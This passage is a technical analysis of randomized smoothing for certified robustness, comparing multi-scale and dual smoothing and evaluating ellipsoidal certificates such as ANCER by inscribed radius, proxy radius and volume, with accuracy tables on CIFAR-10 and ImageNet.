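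The same rule explains why multi-scale smoothing stays far below the best-σ curve at radius 0.5. If the correct label wins 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the system stops there with a radius of 0.25, even if σ = 0.25 would have given 0.7. An image that the σ = 1.0 classifier confidently mislabels never reaches the smaller levels. Without finetuning, the rule reduced the error rate from 51.4% to 19.5%, but errors in which a wrong label won a majority rose from 7.6% to 14.5%.

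The trade-off is even better with only the noise levels 0.25 and 0.5. When both systems were finetuned, multi-scale smoothing reached 85.1% clean accuracy against 75.1% for σ = 0.5 alone, and their certified accuracies were within 0.4 points at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. However, neither system can certify radii beyond 1.6.

These results depend on the classifiers agreeing across noise levels. When Jeong and Shin trained a separate classifier for each level instead of sharing one denoiser across levels, clean accuracy under the three-level rule fell to 70.7% with ordinary noise training and 57.6% with a method that rewards consistent answers.

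For ImageNet, their introduction reports that clean accuracy rose from 30.6% with the baseline of σ = 1.0 to 72.5%. A fixed σ of 0.25 reaches 78.8%. The rule accounts for most of the rise, since it reaches 69.0% before finetuning. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 also rose before finetuning, from 12.6% to 14.6%, but the rule cannot have caused that. With N = 10,000, only σ = 1.0 can certify a radius of 2.0, and both systems use the same classifier at that level, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

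### Predicting the noise level

Dual smoothing replaces the fixed order with a learned choice of noise level. To train the variance estimator, Sun and colleagues computed a rough certified radius for each training image at each candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies. The estimator learned to favor the levels with larger radii. The training target gives partial credit to levels whose radii are close to the largest, because a wrong choice loses only 0.1 when the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but loses 1.6 when they are 0, 1.6 and 0.

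The CIFAR-10 experiments used candidate noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with N = 10,000. One version kept the off-the-shelf classifier. Another finetuned the classifier on images with the noise levels that the estimator had chosen, then retrained the estimator. This finetuned version was compared with multi-scale smoothing using a finetuned denoiser. The best-σ column is for the off-the-shelf classifier.

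| Radius | Best σ | Dual | Dual, finetuned | Multi-scale, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| 0.25 | 73.9 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 54.8 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 41.3 | 45.3 | 39.2 |
| 0.75 | 38.2 | 29.0 | 34.2 | 28.5 |
| 1.0 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| 1.25 | 19.5 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| 1.75 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
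| 2.25 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Finetuned dual smoothing has higher accuracy than multi-scale smoothing at every listed radius except zero, where it is 6 points lower. Sun and colleagues emphasize relative gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The first is a rise from 39.15% to 45.27%, or 6.1 percentage points. Relative gains look larger as accuracy falls, and the 34% gain at radius 2.5 is only 0.8 points.

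### Dual smoothing against fixed noise levels

Dual smoothing compares much less favorably with the best-σ column. With the same off-the-shelf classifier, the best fixed noise level beats it at all eleven radii, though the gap shrinks from 15.7 points at radius 0.5 to 0.3 at 2.5. Finetuned dual smoothing also trails up to radius 1.25, but leads by 1.0 to 1.8 points from 1.5 onward.

This comparison suits a user who knows in advance which perturbation size to defend against. But the best-σ curve combines three classifiers, while each dual-smoothing column describes one system. Jeong and Shin left the curve out of their own comparison because it "does not really construct a concrete classifier".

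A user who doesn't know the radius in advance still has to pick one fixed level, so the natural alternative is to compare dual smoothing with each level over the whole curve. Off the shelf, the results are:

- σ = 0.25 is ahead up to radius 0.75 and certifies nothing at 1.0 or beyond.
- σ = 0.5 is ahead up to radius 1.5 and certifies nothing at 1.75 or beyond.
- σ = 1.0 is behind up to radius 1.0, by 20 points on clean images, and ahead from 1.25 onward.

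No fixed noise level is best at every radius, but σ = 0.5 is a strong competitor to dual smoothing. Estimated from the listed radii, the area under its certified-accuracy curve is about 0.61, against about 0.54 for dual smoothing. Dual smoothing mainly suits users who need some certificates beyond a radius of 1.6, which σ = 0.5 cannot provide, and who find the clean accuracy of σ = 1.0 too low.

To test whether the estimator's choices are better than random ones for that user, we can compare off-the-shelf dual smoothing with a fleet of devices in which 72% always use σ = 1.0 and 28% always use σ = 0.5. Each device has a standard certificate, and on average the fleet certifies 3.5% of images at radius 2.0, the same share as dual smoothing. Dual smoothing has higher clean accuracy (68.3% against 55.0%) and certifies more images at radius 0.5 (41.3% against 36.9%). The fleet certifies more at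 radius 1.0 (21.9% against 19.9%) and at 1.5 (10.6% against 7.6%). So the estimator's choices help at small radii, but at medium radii certifying them loses more certified accuracy than they gain.

That drawback comes from the second certificate. To certify radius 1.5, the estimator (with its own noise level of 1.0) must choose the same level on more than 93% of noisy copies, and the classifier must also pass its own test. More candidate levels make estimation harder. When Sun and colleagues added 0.75 as a fourth level, certified accuracy fell at every radius, including from 41.3% to 35.0% at radius 0.5.

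Dual smoothing comes closer to a fixed σ when it uses fewer noise levels. With only σ = 0.25 and 0.5, its clean accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 73.5% for σ = 0.5 alone, but its certified accuracy was up to 2.7 points lower at radii between 0.5 and 1.25.

### How much of the gain comes from finetuning?

Finetuned dual smoothing adapts its noise to each input and also uses a better classifier than the fixed noise levels do. Its lead at radii from 1.75 onward must come from finetuning the classifier. With N = 10,000, only σ = 1.0 can certify radii above 1.6, and dual smoothing's final radius is never larger than the classifier's own radius at the chosen noise level. With the same classifier, dual smoothing could therefore beat a fixed σ = 1.0 at these radii only through sampling luck.

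At radius 1.5, adaptive noise could in principle help, because noise levels 0.5 and 1.0 can both certify that radius. But off-the-shelf dual smoothing is 3.6 points behind the best fixed level there, and finetuning adds 4.8 points.

Finetuning also helps smoothing with a fixed noise level. Carlini and colleagues finetuned their CIFAR-10 classifier and raised their best certified accuracy from 63.0% to 65.5% at radius 0.5 and from 32.1% to 35.5% at radius 1.0. These values are not directly comparable with the others because they used N = 100,000, although the larger N should explain only about one of the six points between their 63.0% and the 57.0% above. Jeong and Shin, using N = 10,000, finetuned the denoiser and raised certified accuracy for σ = 1.0 from 11.8% to 16.1% at radius 1.5 and from 6.4% to 8.8% at radius 2.0. Both increases are larger than the lead of finetuned dual smoothing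 over the off-the-shelf best-σ curve.

Sun and colleagues do not report results for fixed noise levels with a comparably finetuned classifier. Without that control, their results give no reason to think that dual smoothing beats a well-chosen fixed σ at any radius on CIFAR-10.

Finetuning also complicates the comparison with multi-scale smoothing. Before finetuning, dual smoothing certifies 41.3% at radius 0.5, against 37.4% for multi-scale smoothing in Jeong and Shin's experiments. But it certifies less at radius 1.0 (19.9% against 21.7%) and at 1.5 (7.6% against 11.8%). The classifiers differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, at radius 1.5, multi-scale smoothing matches its σ = 1.0 baseline, while dual smoothing loses about a quarter of its baseline's accuracy.

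The finetuned denoiser also seems to have helped less in Sun and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they used a different classifier. At radius 1.5 their multi-scale system reached 11.4%, only about one percentage point above their off-the-shelf σ = 1.0 classifier, whereas Jeong and Shin reported 16.2%. Dual smoothing's lead at small radii appears with and without finetuning, so it is fairly reliable. The lead at large radii may mostly reflect which network each group finetuned and how well the finetuning worked.

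### The same comparison on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used only the noise levels 0.5 and 1.0, again with N = 10,000. They finetuned the classifier briefly on 2% of the training images and did not retrain the estimator because of the computation required.

| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
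| Dual | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual, finetuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Multi-scale, finetuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

Here dual smoothing never exceeds the best-σ curve, even with finetuning. It is within 5 points of the curve at radii up to 1.5, which is respectable for a single system that also certifies 17.0% at radius 2.0. It beats multi-scale smoothing by 4.8 points at radius 0.5, 7.0 at 1.0 and 2.8 at 1.5.

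At radius 2.0, dual smoothing scores 8.2 points lower than multi-scale smoothing and 7.0 points lower than a fixed σ of 1.0. To certify that radius, it needs the estimator to choose σ = 1.0 on at least 97.7% of noisy copies and the classifier to be equally consistent. Multi-scale smoothing needs only the classifier to be consistent, because it always tries σ = 1.0 first. Multi-scale smoothing is therefore the better choice on ImageNet for users who need the largest radii. For those who care most about radii between 0.5 and 1.5, dual smoothing is better, or a fixed σ of 0.5 if they don't need certificates beyond 1.6.

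## How can the size of a ball and an ellipsoid be compared?

A single radius fully describes a ball, but not the ellipsoids that ANCER and UCAN certify. To compare an ellipsoid with the standard ball, one must either check which perturbations each contains or reduce the ellipsoid to a single number, and the choice of number can change which region ranks as larger.

### The ellipsoidal certificate

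The certificate for unequal noise follows from the standard bound by a change of variables. Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, which gives the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together, can be written as Σ^(1/2)z, where z is independent Gaussian noise of level 1 on every coordinate. If the coordinates of the original noise are independent, Σ^(1/2) multiplies coordinate i of z by its noise level σ_i.

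Now describe each input x by the rescaled input u = Σ^(−1/2)x. Let h be the classifier that converts u back to x and then applies the base classifier f, so h(u) = f(Σ^(1/2)u). Adding z to u has the same effect as adding Σ^(1/2)z to x, so both noisy inputs receive the top label with the same probability p_A. But h sees equal noise of level 1, so the standard bound applies to it. Its smoothed version keeps its answer for every shift of u shorter than Φ⁻¹(p_A). A perturbation δ of x shifts u by Σ^(−1/2)δ, so the original smoothed classifier keeps its answer whenever

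√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For independent coordinates, the left side is √(δ₁²/σ₁² + … + δ_n²/σ_n²), so the certified region is an ellipsoid. Its semi-axis a_i, the distance from its center to its surface along axis i, is σ_iΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Tightness also carries over from u to x, because every base classifier on u corresponds to one on x. Σ and p_A alone are therefore not enough to certify any perturbation outside the ellipsoid.

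Hong and colleagues derive the certificate by rescaling, while Eiras and colleagues extend the Lipschitz proof. The two ellipsoids are identical for Gaussian noise, although Hong and colleagues argue that their derivation gives tighter certificates.

### Containment, inscribed radius and volume

The least disputable way to compare two certified regions is to check whether one contains the other. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if both classifiers give the input the same label and the first certificate's region strictly contains the second's. The larger region then certifies every perturbation that the smaller one does.

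Often, though, neither region contains the other. An ellipse with semi-axes of 0.5 and 2.0 and a disc of equal area are one example. If two ellipsoids have axes in the same directions, one contains the other only if it is at least as long on every axis, which is unlikely when there are 3,072 axes.

Any two regions can be ranked by their inscribed radius, which is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside. For an ellipsoid, this is the shortest semi-axis, min σ_i · Φ⁻¹(p_A). An ellipsoid contains a centered ball exactly when its inscribed radius is at least the ball's radius. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, report only this number. They point out that adding noise to coordinates other than the one with the smallest σ_i affects it only through p_A.

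Volume takes all the axes into account. An ellipsoid in n dimensions has volume

V = π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1) × a₁a₂⋯a_n,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a ball of radius R, the product of the semi-axes is Rⁿ. Setting the two volumes equal gives the proxy radius, the radius of the ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid:

R̃ = (a₁a₂⋯a_n)^(1/n) = Φ⁻¹(p_A) × (σ₁σ₂⋯σ_n)^(1/n).

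The proxy radius is the geometric mean of the semi-axes, so it is never smaller than the inscribed radius, which is the smallest semi-axis. The two are equal only if the region is a ball. A table that gives proxy radii for ellipsoids and ordinary radii for balls therefore uses a more generous measure for the ellipsoids.

UCAN's "alternative Lebesgue measure", or ALM, is the proxy radius under another name, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They also write that it is "not developed to bound the perturbation", but their formal definition of certified accuracy for the ALM contradicts this by requiring the correct answer for every perturbation no longer than the ALM. The certificate does not prove this, because a ball with that radius extends outside the ellipsoid along every semi-axis shorter than the geometric mean.

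### What happens in 3,072 dimensions

In two dimensions, a very short axis makes an ellipse thin and its area small. But with the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, a single short axis has almost no effect on the proxy radius. The table compares five regions, and its third column gives the median distance to the boundary in a random direction.

| Semi-axes | Inscribed radius | Distance in a random direction | Proxy radius | Volume relative to the first row |
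|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| One 0.001, the rest 1 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| 307 at 0.001, the rest 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 10⁻⁹²¹ |
| Half 0.5, half 3 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 10²⁷⁰ |

In the third row, an attacker who knows which axis is short can leave the region by changing one pixel value by 0.001, about a quarter of a step in an 8-bit image. This short axis lowers the proxy radius by only 0.2%, to 0.001^(1/3072) ≈ 0.998. One axis alone would have to shrink to about 10⁻⁹²⁵ to lower the proxy radius to 0.5.

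The attacker does not need to know which axis is short. A random direction in this space typically has a component of about 0.012 along any given axis. A random perturbation of length 0.08 therefore typically moves the input about 0.001 along the short axis, which is enough to reach the boundary. Only about 8% of random perturbations of length 0.5 stay inside the region.

The ellipsoid can have nearly the same proxy radius as the unit ball, even though its boundary is close to the center in most directions, because the proxy radius depends on volume rather than on how far the region extends in a typical direction. Almost all points of the ellipsoid lie at a distance of about 1 from the center, in directions almost exactly perpendicular to the short axis.

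The last row is closer to a trade-off a real method might make. Shortening half the axes to 0.5 and lengthening the others to 3 raises the proxy radius by 22%, but it halves the inscribed radius and brings the boundary closer in a typical direction.

Taking the nth root of the volume hides short axes, but the raw volume exaggerates small differences. Lengthening every axis by 1% multiplies the volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³. In the example with 99,000 agreeing copies, the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2% but the volume by about 21 orders of magnitude. Dividing the orders of magnitude by the number of dimensions gives the average change per axis, also in orders of magnitude.

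### Comparing regions of different shapes

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, compare five kinds of region by volume, which they call "the natural scalar measure for the size of anisotropic certified regions". They report that on CIFAR-10 their method certifies a volume 706 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER does. That is a factor of about 1.7 per axis.

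The method of Pfrommer and colleagues keeps only the 450 directions along which the training images vary most and discards the other 2,622. It adds noise to the part it keeps and classifies the result. If the standard bound gives a radius R in the kept directions, no perturbation whose kept part is shorter than R changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. The discarded part can have any length, because it is removed before classification. The certified region is a cylinder of infinite volume, and Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part that consists of valid images.

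The table shows their median volumes converted into radii. The ℓ1 length of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, and the ℓ∞ length is the largest of these changes.

| Certified region | Median volume | Radius of the ℓ2 ball with this volume | Radius in its own norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ball | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| ANCER ellipsoid | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 0.73 | – |
| Projected cylinder | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 1.24 | – |
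| ℓ1 ball | 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³ | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| ℓ∞ ball | 10⁻⁶¹⁰² | 0.14 | 0.005 |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls have similar radii in their own norms, but their volumes differ by almost 5,200 orders of magnitude. Nearly all of that gap comes from their shapes. An ℓ1 ball of radius r has volume (2r)ⁿ/n!, so at equal radii in 3,072 dimensions its volume is smaller than the ℓ2 ball's by a factor of about 10⁴⁹⁹¹.

The proxy radius leaves this factor out. Eiras and colleagues also define it for stretched ℓ1 balls, again as the geometric mean of the semi-axes, so an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 both have a proxy radius of 1. Hong and colleagues say the factor can be ignored only when the regions compared have the same norm and dimension. So proxy radii of 0.43 for an ℓ1 region and 0.51 for an ellipsoid are not on the same scale, and neither are proxy radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

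Regions of different shapes can still be compared by checking whether one contains the other. The ℓ2 length of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.51 contains the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.43. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside that ℓ1 ball has a radius of only 0.43/√3072 ≈ 0.008.

The volume of the projected cylinder is also hard to interpret for another reason. Pfrommer and colleagues cannot compute it exactly, so they report the lower bound

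π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1) × r^p × (1 − 2r − 2t)^(n−p).

Here p = 450 is the number of kept directions, and t measures how close the image's pixel values remain to the limits of the valid range after the best possible shift along the discarded directions. The bound holds for any r up to the certified radius R, within the valid range. A larger r makes the last factor smaller, so the bound is largest when r is the smaller of R and p(1 − 2t)/(2n).

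For CIFAR-10, the second value is at most 450/6,144 ≈ 0.073, and the median volume implies that it is typically about 0.015. An image certified at 0.02 and one certified at 0.5 would then get the same reported volume. The true volume grows with R, but for most images this lower bound depends on the image and the projection, and hardly on the classifier's confidence.

The inscribed radius of the cylinder is R, since an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the kept directions. Pfrommer and colleagues found that these radii are similar to those of standard smoothing, so their method gains little or nothing on that measure. Its accuracy on clean images is also 2 points lower (85.8% against 87.8%).

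### Radii depend on where the noise enters

Rescaling turned an ellipsoid into a ball, so the shape of a region depends on the units of its coordinates. Pixels share a natural unit, but other data may not. If one coordinate is a person's age in years and another is savings in dollars, switching to thousands of dollars can change which axis of an ellipsoid is shortest and which of two ellipsoids has the larger inscribed radius.

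Volume has the advantage that any invertible linear change of units multiplies all volumes by the same factor, which preserves the ratio of two volumes and the ratio of the two proxy radii. Containment does not depend on the units either.

Preprocessing can cause larger problems than a change of units. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified classifiers for spoken keywords and for environmental sounds. With σ = 0.0025, both had a median radius of 0.007996. This is the largest radius possible with that σ, N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, so we learn little from it about either classifier.

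Relative to the signal, the keyword certificate covers perturbations about 2.2 times as large as the environmental-sound certificate does. The keyword recordings were 83.98 decibels above the certified perturbation, and the environmental sounds were 90.97 decibels above it. They differ because Park and colleagues brought all recordings to the same average loudness, but the environmental clips last five seconds and the keyword clips one. The environmental clips therefore have five times as many samples and √5 ≈ 2.2 times the ℓ2 norm.

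Park and colleagues also moved the noise from the waveform to log-mel features, which describe how much energy a recording has in each frequency band. For environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, the share of clips with a correct label and a positive radius rose from 65.5% to 68.4%. But the new radius measures changes to the features rather than to the waveform. Different waveforms can have the same features, and the conversion is not linear, so a ball of features does not correspond to any ball of waveforms. The two certificates therefore can't be compared by volume or inscribed radius.

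When Park and colleagues clipped each keyword recording to values between −1 and 1 after adding noise, the same share fell from 92.3% to 80.1%. The region is still an ordinary ball of waveforms, but the certificate now applies to a classifier that includes the clipping. They report that with clipping, the total change to the recording has a norm about 270 times that of the added noise. Their decibel figures imply an average signal level of about 1, so many peaks were outside the limits before any noise was added. Most of the change must come from clipping those peaks.

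### Which measure fits which threat?

If an attacker may use any perturbation up to some ℓ2 length, the inscribed radius is the right measure, because the attacker can choose the direction in which the ellipsoid is shortest.

The region's short axes are also likely to lie along the pixels the classifier relies on most, where they do the most harm. Hong and colleagues can train UCAN's noise to increase either the smallest noise level or the geometric mean. They explain that a noise pattern learned for a whole dataset can put little noise on the pixels that matter most for the label and more on the others. This preserves accuracy and keeps the geometric mean high, so it is a sensible way to increase volume, but it makes the region shortest along the most important pixels.

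The answer changes when the attacker cannot use every direction. In the example with one axis of 0.001, suppose the short axis belongs to a feature the attacker cannot alter. The part of the region the attacker can reach is then a ball of radius 1, so the inscribed radius of 0.001 greatly understates the robustness against this attacker.

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford et al., 2021) studies several tasks of this kind. Someone disguising malware has to keep the program working, and one class of attacks, which adds bytes to a file, changes only three groups of its features. In credit applications, features such as age and number of dependents are correlated, so many combinations would look implausible. Erdemir and colleagues describe realistic perturbations with an ellipsoid based on the covariance of real data, which allows larger changes in directions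 where the data vary more.

There is some evidence that an ellipsoid of this shape matches real attacks. One detector of malicious PDF files was trained against perturbations from such an ellipsoid, and another against perturbations from a ball, with about the same average length. When an attack modified actual files, the ellipsoid-trained detector caught 92.9% of them and the ball-trained detector caught 87.4%. The two detectors were almost equally accurate on unaltered files.

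They also certified a detector of spam accounts by adding noise with a matching covariance. For the detector trained on the ellipsoid, the share of certified samples rose from 61.8% with equal noise to 90.1% with matching noise. Since the two certificates cover different sets of perturbations, the rise does not mean that the detector withstands an unrestricted attacker more often. Their theorem also certifies a smaller ellipsoid than it could. With the 31 features of this task, the ellipsoid has the right shape, but its axes are about a quarter shorter than those of the tight certificate.

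When the set of allowed perturbations is known, the test is whether the certified region contains all of it, which means every allowed δ must satisfy √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the allowed set is itself an ellipsoid and the noise has the same shape, one number is again enough for the comparison, which is how far the set can grow before it touches the certified boundary. The volume of the certified region does not show whether the allowed set is contained, since much of that volume may consist of perturbations that cannot occur.

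Volume is most useful for finding out where a classifier is robust. Eiras and colleagues argue that a ball stops at the nearest decision boundary, so it can't show how robust the classifier is in the many directions where the boundary is far away. They examined one CIFAR-10 image along the directions in which the classifier's output curves most and least. The ellipsoid reached much further than a ball where the curvature was high in one direction and low in the other, but was only slightly better where it was high in both. ANCER searches for the largest-volume ellipsoid that contains the best ball it has found. When the result does contain that ball, the extra volume is a real gain because every perturbation the ball certified is still certified.

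Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, used volume descriptively before ANCER, without randomized smoothing. They certified boxes that allow each pixel its own maximum change, maximized the boxes' volume, and reported the geometric mean of the pixel limits. For one network trained on handwritten digits to resist attacks, that mean was 0.168, compared with 0.069 when all pixels had the same limit. They note that a larger volume need not mean a larger limit for every feature.

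The individual limits were more informative than their mean. In a network trained to tell 1 from 7, the limits were small around the horizontal stroke at the top of the 7, which distinguishes the two digits, and large along the vertical stroke they share. The pattern was similar from image to image, so Liu and colleagues could use it to describe which pixels the network relies on in general.

Safe directions can also matter for security. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier using only directions that together account for about 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10 images. When allowed to change each pixel roughly four times as much as an unrestricted attack, this attack succeeded about as often, and people could still easily recognize the images. A classifier that discards these directions is provably immune to such attacks. Its inscribed radius does not reflect this protection,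 and its volume combines it with everything else that affects volume, whereas the formula for the cylinder specifies which perturbations are harmless.

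## How much do ellipsoidal certificates gain on each measure?

ANCER (Eiras et al.) provides the clearest comparison. It certifies the same networks with a fixed σ, with one noise level per input and with one ellipsoid per input, and reports both the inscribed radius and the proxy radius of the ellipsoids.

### How ANCER chooses an ellipsoid

For each input, ANCER starts from the single noise level σ_iso found by the search of Alfarra and colleagues, which gives a ball of radius r_iso. It then looks for a separate noise level for each coordinate. Ideally, it would solve this problem:

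maximize Φ⁻¹(p_A) × (σ₁σ₂⋯σ_n)^(1/n), subject to min σ_i × Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≥ r_iso.

The first expression is the proxy radius, and the constraint makes the ellipsoid contain the starting ball. The problem is hard because p_A depends on every σ_i.

Eiras and colleagues therefore solve an easier version of the problem. They maximize the proxy radius plus a multiple of the inscribed radius, and only require each σ_i to be at least σ_iso. Their published code gives the two radii equal weight. The search takes 100 gradient steps with 100 noisy copies per step, and the final certificate uses N = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

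The easier version no longer guarantees containment, because extra noise can lower p_A. Suppose the search starts at σ_iso = 0.5 with Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2, so the proxy and inscribed radii are both 1.0 and sum to 2.0. If it raises the noise on some pixels until the geometric mean is 0.7, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls to 1.8, the proxy radius becomes 1.26 and the inscribed radius 0.9. Their sum rises to 2.16, so the search selects this ellipsoid even though it no longer contains the original ball.

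### Splitting the gain into three parts

For the CIFAR-10 networks trained with the method of Cohen and colleagues, the ACR is 0.722 with a fixed σ, 1.117 with a per-input σ and 1.449 for ANCER's inscribed balls. ANCER's average proxy radius is 1.772. The table splits the total gain for these and the other networks. The last two rows are for uniform instead of Gaussian noise, with perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm.

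| Dataset and training method | Fixed σ | Gain from per-input σ | Further gain in inscribed radius | Gain only in volume | ANCER's proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | 0.722 | 0.395 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, Salman | 0.834 | 0.177 | 0.213 | 0.349 | 1.573 |
| CIFAR-10, Zhai (MACER) | 0.970 | 0.037 | 0.129 | 0.345 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, Cohen | 1.098 | 0.136 | 0.576 | 0.171 | 1.981 |
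| ImageNet, Salman | 1.287 | 0.141 | 0.379 | 0.158 | 1.965 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 0.775 | 0.171 | 0.034 | 0.124 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 0.683 | 0.046 | 0.001 | 0.783 | 1.513 |

In the first row, the difference between 1.772 and 0.722 is 1.050, of which 0.395 comes from choosing σ per input and 0.655 from the ellipsoid. Crediting the ellipsoid with the whole difference would overstate its contribution by more than half.

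The two measures differ most on ImageNet under ℓ1. Replacing per-input balls with per-input ellipsoid-like regions raises the ACR from 0.729 to 0.730 and the average proxy radius from 0.729 to 1.513. An attacker with a fixed ℓ1 budget therefore faces almost the same limit as before. The ACR probably gains so little because the ℓ1 formula multiplies the smallest noise scale by the difference between the top two class probabilities. That difference cannot exceed 1 and was probably already high for most images, whereas Φ⁻¹(p_A) can still increase when p_A is 0.98.

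These averages combine several networks, trained at noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 1.0 on ImageNet. The 0.722 matches the area under the best-σ curve, so no fixed-σ classifier achieves it. For one network, trained at σ = 1.0 with the method of Salman and colleagues, the sequence is 0.565, 0.694, 0.871 and 0.992. All three parts are again similar in size.

### Why does the inscribed ball grow?

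A search for volume can produce larger balls than a search for the largest ball because unequal noise in effect changes the base classifier. Let s be the smallest of the noise levels σ_i. Adding noise with these levels is the same as adding equal noise of level s to every coordinate and then adding independent extra noise to the coordinates where σ_i exceeds s. We can treat the second step as part of the base classifier, which then adds noise to some pixels before it labels the image. The standard theorem allows a base classifier to be random. Smoothing this new classifier with equal noise of level s gives the same p_A as smoothing the original with unequal noise, and the certified radius is sΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the inscribed radius.

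So an inscribed ball is always a standard Gaussian certificate for a modified base classifier. It grows only when s is larger or the classifier returns the same class more often after the blurring. The shape of the region does not directly increase this measure.

The blurring has a large effect on ANCER's results. With the ImageNet networks trained by Cohen and colleagues, ANCER's best certified accuracy was 70% at both radius 0 and radius 0.5, compared with 59% for per-input σ at radius 0.5. At least one network therefore certified, at radius 0.5, nearly every image it labeled correctly.

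To check whether ANCER was only benefiting from a longer search, Eiras and colleagues gave the isotropic search 100 additional steps on one CIFAR-10 network. The resulting noise levels were distributed much like ANCER's smallest noise levels, but ANCER's values of Φ⁻¹(p_A) were clearly larger. They conclude that ANCER's noise fits the decision boundaries better. ANCER's strongest noise generally falls on background pixels, which supports this explanation. The largest noise level on an image can be five times the smallest.

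The check compares distributions over the test set, so it does not rule out that the isotropic search assigned the right mix of noise levels to the wrong images. According to Súkeník and colleagues, that search used a single noisy copy per step, which makes such errors likely, while ANCER used 100. An isotropic search with 100 copies per step would show how much of the 0.332 depends on unequal noise.

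### Very large radii on a few images

Much of the gain in ACR on CIFAR-10 comes from radii that few images reach. We estimated the area under each certified-accuracy curve up to radius 2.5 by joining the published points with straight lines. For the networks trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, the area is about 0.72 with a fixed σ, 0.93 with a per-input σ and 1.14 for ANCER's inscribed balls. The rest of ANCER's 1.449, about 0.31, must come from the 10% of images with radii above 2.5. Those images would need an average radius between 5 and 6, whereas a fixed σ of 1.0 cannot certify a radius above 3.8.

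One possible cause is a search that kept raising σ, as in the disc example. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so if a network returned "frog" for every heavily noised picture, the real frogs would count as correct with enormous radii. The averages are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, of networks trained with MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues. It uses inscribed radii for ANCER.

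| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ | 87 | 76 | 59 | 37 | 24 | 14 | 9 |
| Per-input σ | 88 | 80 | 66 | 40 | 17 | 9 | 6 |
| ANCER | 84 | 80 | 67 | 34 | 15 | 11 | 9 |

ANCER has the highest ACR, at 1.136, compared with 1.007 for per-input σ and 0.970 for the fixed σ. But its certified accuracy is lower than that of both isotropic methods at radii 0, 1.0 and 1.5, and lower than that of the fixed σ at 2.0. Up to radius 2.5, the estimated area under the certified accuracy curve is 0.92 for the fixed σ, 0.90 for per-input σ and 0.88 for ANCER, so ANCER's advantage in ACR comes entirely from the 9% of images with larger radii.

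This result also shows that ANCER's ellipsoids do not always contain the ball from the isotropic search. If they always did, and kept the ball's label, ANCER would certify at least as many images as per-input σ at every radius. At radius 1.0 ANCER certifies 34% of images and per-input σ certifies 40%, so containment must have failed for at least about 6% of images on some network. This can happen because the extra noise lowers confidence, or because ANCER abstains when two certified regions overlap.

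Eiras and colleagues counted how often ANCER did at least as well as both alternatives on the same image. Here are their results for ℓ2:

| Dataset and training method | Inscribed radius at least as large | Proxy radius at least as large |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | 83% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, Salman | 73% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhai (MACER) | 50% | 69% |
| ImageNet, Cohen | 94% | 96% |
| ImageNet, Salman | 90% | 93% |

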